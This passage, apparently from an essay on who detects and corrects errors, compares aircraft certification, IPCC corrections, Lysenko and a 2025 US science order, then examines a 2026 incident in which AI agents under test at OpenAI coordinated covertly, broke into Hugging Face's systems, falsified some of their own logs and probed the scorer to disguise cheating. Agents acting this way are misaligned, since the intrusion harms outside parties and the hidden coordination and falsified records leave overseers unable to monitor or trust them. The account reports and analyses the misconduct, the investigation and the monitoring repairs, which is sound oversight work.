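The aircraft had software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's engineers originally let the software move the tail's horizontal surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. They later raised this to 2.5 degrees, but the company did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a false activation and judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the employees acting for the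 FAA knew about this result and did not pass it on.

False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Like Gujarat's auditors, these employees depended on the company they were checking.

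The FAA, the outside authority, also performed badly. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, yet the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The failure suggests that checkers inside a company need protection from their managers, and that an outside authority must be willing to act on a danger it knows about. It does not show that delegation usually fails, because company employees have helped to certify many aircraft with excellent records. FAA staff might also have missed the fault if they had done all the work themselves.

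Congress tightened the system in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and by forbidding companies to interfere with those employees. Investigators can also disagree without either overruling the other, as they did after the second crash. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. The NTSB published its objections separately when the Ethiopians left them out of their report.

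### The glaciers that were supposed to vanish by 2035

In 2007 one volume of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) calculated that, to disappear by 2035, the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999. It also pointed out that they cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. The IPCC's area figures probably came from a 1996 paper on glaciers and ice caps worldwide, which gave the date as 2350.

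The IPCC cited a report by the conservation charity WWF, but *Drilling Down* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) found a closer match in an Indian environmental magazine. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but the magazine divided by 21 years instead and printed 135 metres a year. The IPCC's table had the same mistake, whereas WWF had the correct figure, so the IPCC had almost certainly copied the magazine.

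Several people had noticed problems before publication. One reviewer asked how glaciers that were going to disappear could still cover 100,000 square kilometres. Another supplied references suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the authors replied that they could not obtain these. The Japanese government questioned the stated probability. The authors wrote in eight replies on this section that they had revised the text, but Banerjee and Collins found no change in five of those cases. Georg Kaser, an author of another volume of the report, says he warned the IPCC in 2006. The problems had been detected, but the response to them did not meet Longino's condition of uptake.

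The mistake stayed in print for nearly three years. On 20 January 2010, the day Cogley's letter appeared online, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the date was poorly substantiated but maintained that its general conclusion about shrinking glaciers was sound. *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'* (AFP, 2010) reports that India's environment minister, who had repeatedly challenged the IPCC on glaciers, felt "vindicated". He also held that no conclusive evidence linked warming to melting glaciers. Critics can be right about an error and wrong about much else, which is one reason to let them raise complaints but have someone else decide them.

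### Outside diagnosis of the IPCC

In March 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. A committee of twelve experts, most of them from outside climate science, wrote the resulting report, *Climate change assessments* (2010). The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, awarded a $950,000 contract for the work. The committee was not fully an outside authority, because the IPCC's chair had helped to commission it and nobody had to follow its recommendations. It was still free to criticise, and it judged the IPCC's procedures without trying to revise the IPCC's scientific conclusions.

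The committee traced the glacier error to authors who had not considered good criticism and to the "review editors" who should have made them consider it. The people in charge of each volume chose these editors, so the review could not be truly independent. Reviewers sent 90,000 comments on the drafts, more than the authors could answer carefully. The committee also noticed that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute easily. Counting errors would not reveal this problem, because a vague enough statement never turns out to be false.

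The IPCC (2012) reported that by June 2012 it had adopted most of the recommendations, including stronger rules for reviews and for sources that had not been peer reviewed. It created an executive committee to act between its yearly meetings, as the InterAcademy Council had advised, but the council had wanted the committee to include three independent members. The committee members who attended a meeting in December 2025 all held IPCC posts or represented a region (IPCC, 2026).

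The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors in May 2011. Its leaders had been discussing one since May 2010 (IPCC (2010)), three months before the council reported, so the outside review cannot take all the credit. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time, and excludes new discoveries and differences of opinion. The IPCC (2011) sets out how it works for an error in a chapter:

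1. Anyone can report an alleged error to the IPCC's secretariat, which passes it to the current leaders of the relevant working group.
2. If those leaders agree that no action is needed, the case ends. Otherwise, they consult the chapter's lead authors.
3. If the authors accept that they made a mistake, they draft a correction for the leaders to approve, sometimes with the help of other experts.
4. If the authors disagree, a small group reviews the text. A dispute that continues goes to an independent committee of at least three experts who worked on neither that assessment nor the current one.
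5. If nobody can reach agreement even then, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum", which describes the claim and leaves it for a future assessment.

The last step is unusual and valuable because readers learn about a dispute even when the authors refuse to give way. The second step is the weakest. If leaders wrongly agree to dismiss a complaint, no independent expert sees it and the complainant cannot appeal. The IPCC's chair also chooses the members of the independent committee.

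The IPCC's *Errata & Citations* lists corrections up to October 2025, so the procedure is in regular use, but the list does not show how many valid complaints the IPCC rejected. Even small corrections can take time. In March 2024, Mokssit (2024), then the IPCC's secretary, asked governments to approve removing the word "including" from a summary they had approved a year earlier, because it made Indigenous Peoples part of civil society. Governments had two weeks to object.

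### Soviet genetics under Lysenko

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected the idea of genes and taught that plants and animals could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. He promised quick improvements in harvests and won Joseph Stalin's support. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, was in prison from 1940 until his death in 1943.

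In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his speech. Stalin had edited the speech himself. Officials then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and stopped the teaching of genetics. Biologists who reported results that supported genetics were now contradicting the state, so they were punished for exposing a mistake when they would normally have been rewarded.

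The mistake was detectable throughout. Biologists abroad continued to work on genetics, and about 300 Soviet scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955. American farmers had switched most of their maize to high-yielding hybrids by the mid-1940s, while Lysenko opposed the inbreeding used to produce them. The Academy of Sciences sent a commission to inspect Lysenko's experimental farm only after Nikita Khrushchev, his second powerful patron, fell in 1964. The commission found serious faults in his celebrated results on dairy cattle. This ordinary inspection helped to end the capture of Soviet biology by a political patron.

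Lysenko's career establishes that a government can keep a large scientific community from correcting a known error for decades. It does not prove that all political control of research does as much damage. Nobody can say exactly how much his ideas reduced food production, because Soviet agriculture also suffered from forced collectivisation, war and bad planning.

### The American order of May 2025

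On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on the science federal agencies produce and use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild public trust. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), requires research to be reproducible, transparent, open about error, sceptical of its assumptions and free from conflicts of interest, among other criteria. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows, and must protect employees who hold dissenting scientific opinions. Many reformers worried about failed replications have asked for similar things.

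The government bases its case on replication failures, falsified data and complaints about the previous administration. It objects, for example, that agencies relied on a climate scenario with implausibly high coal use, a criticism that some climate scientists share. It also cites a fisheries agency that adopted a worst-case projection for endangered whales although it thought the projection was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion. The whale case is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but the court provided that scrutiny under existing law and did not need the power to write a new projection.

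Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, welcomed the order as a "sea-change" that confronts the reproducibility crisis (CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*). *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, disputes the order's opening claim about falling trust. Surveys found that trust in scientists was lower than before the pandemic but had recently begun to recover.

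Other critics, including Brian Nosek, who leads the Center for Open Science, have focused on who enforces the order. In each agency, a "senior appointee" runs the process for judging alleged violations and correcting scientific information. This person is either a presidential appointee or another senior official from outside the career civil service. The appointee may consult scientific experts when setting up the process, but does not have to. Unless another law provides otherwise, this process is the only way to deal with an alleged violation. President Biden's 2021 policy, which agencies must undo under the order, had given the leading role in scientific integrity to a senior career employee.

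The nine criteria are reasonable aims, but they leave an appointee wide discretion. Almost any study could be criticised for too little scepticism about its assumptions, and an appointee can look for faults in a study with an unwelcome result while ignoring equally weak studies with welcome ones. The order also tells agencies to review regulations, guidance and scientific evaluations from January 2021 to January 2025, the previous president's term, whereas a neutral search for errors would sample every administration's work.

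The White House issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies published plans that August. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, included support for replication studies in its plan. In a second order, also in August, the president told agencies to seek a commitment to "gold standard science" from applicants for federal grants, which extended the policy to university researchers.

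The most worrying case came in November 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page on autism. The new text said that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism was "not an evidence-based claim". It cited the Information Quality Act, the law that the May order uses for corrections, and a health department spokesman described the change as gold standard science. Agency scientists told reporters that nobody had consulted them. The page argued that studies had not ruled out a link for every infant vaccine, but very few safety claims could meet that standard of proof. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children had found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. This evidence does not establish that officials used the order's formal procedure, but they used its language to replace a well-supported finding.

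The order resembles Lysenko's regime only in allowing someone who owes their post to a political leader to correct what government scientists report. It is far less severe, since it imposes no official theory and American scientists can still publish findings that the government dislikes. Its disclosure rules could also help outsiders expose bad corrections as well as bad research.

### Who starts, holds, publishes and changes

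| Case | Who can start an inquiry | Who controls the evidence | Who publishes | Who can change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air accidents | The NTSB | The NTSB, which can compel testimony | The NTSB, with a public file of evidence | Board members, by vote |
| IPCC errors | Anyone can complain, but IPCC leaders decide whether to proceed | The IPCC, which publishes review comments | The IPCC | IPCC leaders, usually with the authors; governments approve changes to summaries |
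| Soviet genetics after 1948 | In practice, only people with party support | Lysenko and his allies, in the main institutes | Journals under political control | Party leaders |
| US order of 2025 | The agency, through the appointee's process | The agency, which must release much of it | The agency | The agency, under the appointee's direction |

The NTSB's Board members are political appointees who can change what the staff have written, so the agency's good reputation cannot be due entirely to keeping such appointees away from findings. The president nominates the members, but the Senate must confirm them, they serve five-year terms (NTSB), and several of them must vote in public on evidence that anyone can read. A member who wanted to protect the FAA would have to persuade colleagues and explain away the evidence, whereas an agency's senior appointee under the 2025 order faces no such vote.

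These protections depend on presidents respecting the members' terms, because a president who can replace a whole board can influence its findings without the legal power to change them. The law allows a president to remove a Board member only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term had ended. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that the departure of Brown's successor would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived by October. In 2026, the administration also dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Foundation's independent board, according to one of them (CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*).

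## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and its investigation

When AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's computers in July 2026, outsiders could study the agents' records only with OpenAI's permission, and only to answer questions OpenAI had agreed to. An airline, by contrast, cannot refuse an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board.

OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and it intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. But about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates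 AI models. About 700 of these agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some 95 per cent of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

OpenAI reports that over three days the agents ran commands on 41 of the processing units behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

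### Who noticed, and what they did about it

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving one another notes on an internal software service. |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue. |
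| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity makes the service fail. Staff discover that agents have gained control of it, rebuild it and restart the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to agents that have taken over part of its own research network. |
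| 20–21 July | The two companies connect their investigations, and OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. It made the discovery itself and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Sources quoted by Reuters also said that OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face's announcement, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

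Even the alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, not the activity at Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face material among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face recognised some of it, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the source by comparing their evidence.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, its staff knew that agents in a security test were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, staff found that agents had taken control of the software service. They fixed the flaw that allowed this and restarted the tests, but the leaders responsible for incident response did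 not understand that the agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered. A day later, the agents had a new message board. Like the water laboratory's staff who replaced the lamp, OpenAI's staff had detected a problem and made a repair, but they had not identified the agents' conduct as the cause.

These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A large research network produces many alerts, and OpenAI has not said how many similar ones were harmless, so outsiders can't judge how careless the 27 June decision was.

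None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts, which log each agent's actions and written reasoning, found between three and six agents that had considered doing so.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR, the AI safety group Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

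The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had added the question of whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the notes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had handled the incident and whether its planned repairs would work.

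METR had recently argued for investigations that would examine some of these issues, including causes in training and whether a developer's remedies address those causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They did speak with nine of the company's researchers and found them forthcoming.

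At first the reviewers had about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI soon increased to about 285. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find out who had written only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the reviewers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers found the exact action behind 93. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

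This check was the most valuable in the review because it measured what the company's first selection had left out. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million each, reading them all would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested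 that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

The reviewers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out. Their figures for the agents' motives are therefore less certain than the result of their test of whether the data was complete, which OpenAI repeated on a larger sample.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. In return, the reviewers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything else that mattered to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but the missing training details are directly relevant to the cause of the behaviour.

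OpenAI also commented on several drafts. The reviewers admit that while editing they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgements, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee from the organisation it was checking, unlike Gujarat's auditors under the old system, but it needs developers' goodwill to carry out such investigations.

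### Where the two reports differ

The reviewers' report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August, and the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's before then. OpenAI wrote more about the causes because its staff could examine how the models were trained. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied the original instead and was rewarded, which made similar conduct more likely. Such probing of forbidden parts of the system increased during one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common during that run, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

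OpenAI also found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part in the discussion. Both findings support OpenAI's explanation that persistent agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to succeed.

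The reviewers mainly contributed a detailed account of what the agents did together and what they wrote as they did it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. Many had written that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps, but these reservations rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

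In its report, OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, but the reviewers think that most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The reviewers' AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled learning about the scorer as the main goal of about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' logs as the main goal of about 30. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

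If the reviewers are right, hiding the answers more securely would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. The agents were also trying to deceive the scorer about how they had reached an answer. They expected it to check this, but OpenAI had not set it up to do so.

The reports also appear to conflict over the agents' records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The reviewers found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all were small tests that were easy to spot. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to alter past entries. The reviewers saw no such attempt succeed either. Investigators and monitoring tools depend on these records, so OpenAI should explain the difference.

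OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances. An intrusion on this scale may be rare, but the individual circumstances behind it were not. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make sure every training task can be solved as intended, and its researchers told the reviewers that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

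Neither report explains why the staff's observations in May and June did not lead to a stronger response. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Understanding how people acted, rather than how the models behaved, may be most useful for preventing another failure of this kind, but the public has only the company's own brief account of what people did.

### The repairs OpenAI announced

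OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 19 July and blocked them completely the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but six days later, on 29 July, they found another version of the model and shut that down too.

The longer-term plan includes stronger isolation for agents, training that discourages cheating and clearer rules about who can halt a test. AI monitors will read agents' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff of a worrying case within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, in one of the failures OpenAI describes, staff let a suspicious test run because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule directly addresses this by making a pause the default, though it will interrupt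 some harmless research.

Some of these changes were unfinished in August. For example, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company and a scale for rating how serious an alert is.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the work. The maker of the software service that the agents took over helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws and check the patches. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings and suggest improvements, but OpenAI's report includes no separate statement from CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess the repairs. OpenAI says two other groups have reviewed the repairs, though neither is an outside authority as defined here. They are its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

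OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the monitor should do well on this incident because its designers had just spent weeks studying it. A harder test would follow Rahman's idea of planting faults. An outside team could stage different kinds of misconduct without telling the staff when, then count how many produced an alert within 30 minutes and record whether anyone paused the test.

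### Questions from the Senate and three dismissals

On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) put questions to OpenAI that the METR and Redwood review had not been allowed to address. It asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. It also asked why OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate. Outside researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew by June about one such case, involving a German website.

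A single senator can embarrass a company that does not answer but cannot compel it to answer, whereas a Senate committee can issue a subpoena. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Police and prosecutors can compel evidence, but their task is to establish whether somebody committed a crime, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

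On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the review, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules.

The three replied on 8 October with an open letter, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They denied any improper communication with METR or leaking to a news site concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and they feared that OpenAI might use the affair to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see.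 They urged OpenAI to keep its commitments to place outside safety auditors within the company and to preserve its ability to monitor its models.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that IT staff had not removed it after she later asked them to. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

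OpenAI rejected this version of events on 9 October. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident and did not publish the details.

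Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true, because an employee whose job is to talk to reviewers can still send them something the rules forbid. A company can also use a real but minor violation as a pretext. To find out what happened, an investigator would need the written policies, the messages and a record of how OpenAI had treated similar violations by staff who did not work on safety. An employer may have good reasons to keep such files from the public, but it could show them to an independent investigator in confidence.

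The dismissals could discourage candour even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to tell reviewers as little as possible. NASA removes names from pilots' reports because of this kind of fear. Clear written rules about what staff may show a reviewer would help OpenAI protect its secrets and help employees know when they are safe.

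According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers addressed their letter to three OpenAI bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. If these bodies take up the complaint, they will be judging their own organisation's conduct.

### If OpenAI had invited nobody

The public would have known about the intrusion without METR and Redwood, because Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source without help. Its later analysis covered some of the agents' behaviour. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do.

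OpenAI might well have published its own report anyway. It disclosed the missed warnings and the training problems from its own records, although they reflected badly on it. But readers would have had no outside evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task, that almost all of those already on the message board joined in, or that none of them alerted a human. Readers would probably have accepted that the agents mainly wanted the answers, and would have had no reason to question OpenAI's assurance about its logs.

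Without the reviewers, OpenAI might also have known less. It gathered the fuller set of transcripts after they showed that the earlier selection left out most of the activity, and it drew on their work for its own report. But no outsider examined why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue on 27 June, because OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed to leave that question out.

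## How often AI evaluators err and who finds their mistakes

The tasks that no model had ever solved in the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion may be very hard, or they may be flawed. People who re-examined other AI tests have found many tasks that a model could not pass by following the instructions, and many correct answers marked as wrong.

Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. A benchmark's answer key has the same role as the water laboratory's calibration solution. Evaluators compare every answer with the key, so a mistake in the key distorts every model's score, and rerunning the test will not reveal the mistake.

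### Wrong answers in the answer key

In January 2025 the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, which now has 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than about five minutes. The organisers later offered rewards for finding errors. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the answers, and with about 18 per cent of those in biology, chemistry and health.

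FutureHouse, an outside research organisation, got a higher figure. In July 2025, six months after the release of Humanity's Last Exam, it reported that published literature contradicted about 29 per cent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, and it is probably not a gas. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

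The organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, which helps to explain the errors. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and the models can solve 90 per cent of the rest. Only 95 of the sound questions are accepted, but so are nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the finished exam is then faulty, compared with 5 per cent of the submissions.

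Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked explanation. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all the gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam. Alibaba had an interest in the results because it develops models that are tested on this exam, but it published its reasons for each question.

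Physicists have since found similar faults in their own field's benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to review 308 apparent mistakes by models on six physics benchmarks. The specialists blamed the question or its official answer in 194 cases, the grading in 95, and the model in only 19. In one grading error, a program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equivalent expression.

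For four of the six benchmarks, the specialists reviewed only questions that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions are concentrated in that group, so these figures do not mean that most physics questions are faulty. The specialists also had no comparable reason to re-examine answers marked correct, so they would have missed most errors in the model's favour.

One of the benchmarks, CritPt, was particularly hard to check because its makers keep the answers secret so that models can't learn them in training. Ansari and colleagues therefore had specialists work out their own answers to 56 of its 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83 per cent against these answers before anyone had changed a question, compared with a published score of 32 per cent on all 70. Faulty grading may explain much of the gap, but so may differences in how the two groups ran the model. Outsiders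 can't settle this without seeing the official answers.

The quickest correction came in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed several problems, but when they consulted the physicists who had written them, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with the model's, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers fixed the answers before publishing the test. It helped that the physicists who wrote the problems were on the team.

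Here the model acted as a second checker, but it could expose only mistakes it did not share with the experts. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. An automated review after the final runs also found two questions that did not specify which conventions to use, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept the alternatives they had seen.

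### Coding tests that reject working code

A benchmark can also be badly flawed despite a long history of careful checking. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives models real faults in open-source software to fix, then runs hidden tests on the repaired program. OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected good repairs. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

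Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using this version too. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59 per cent of the tasks (about 82), or 16 per cent of the full verified set. In one, passing the hidden tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some of the original repairs from memory, so a high score partly measured what they had seen in training.

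OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Others were moving to it too, including the Center for AI Safety, which added it to a public dashboard of AI progress, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

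An automated system screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Engineers judged 249 of them to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the overall share of broken tasks at about 30 per cent. In an example from The Decoder, the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed them would fail.

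Some of the faults raise scores. The best models passed 80 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model must pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach that figure, even if it passes every sound one. Some broken tasks have tests so shallow that an incomplete repair passes. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out. The score therefore includes both undeserved failures and undeserved passes, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct it.

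OpenAI withdrew its endorsement and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. It uses benchmark results in safety decisions as well as in marketing. For safety decisions, an answer key that understates a model's abilities can be more dangerous than one that overstates them, because a developer might release the model without safeguards it needs.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

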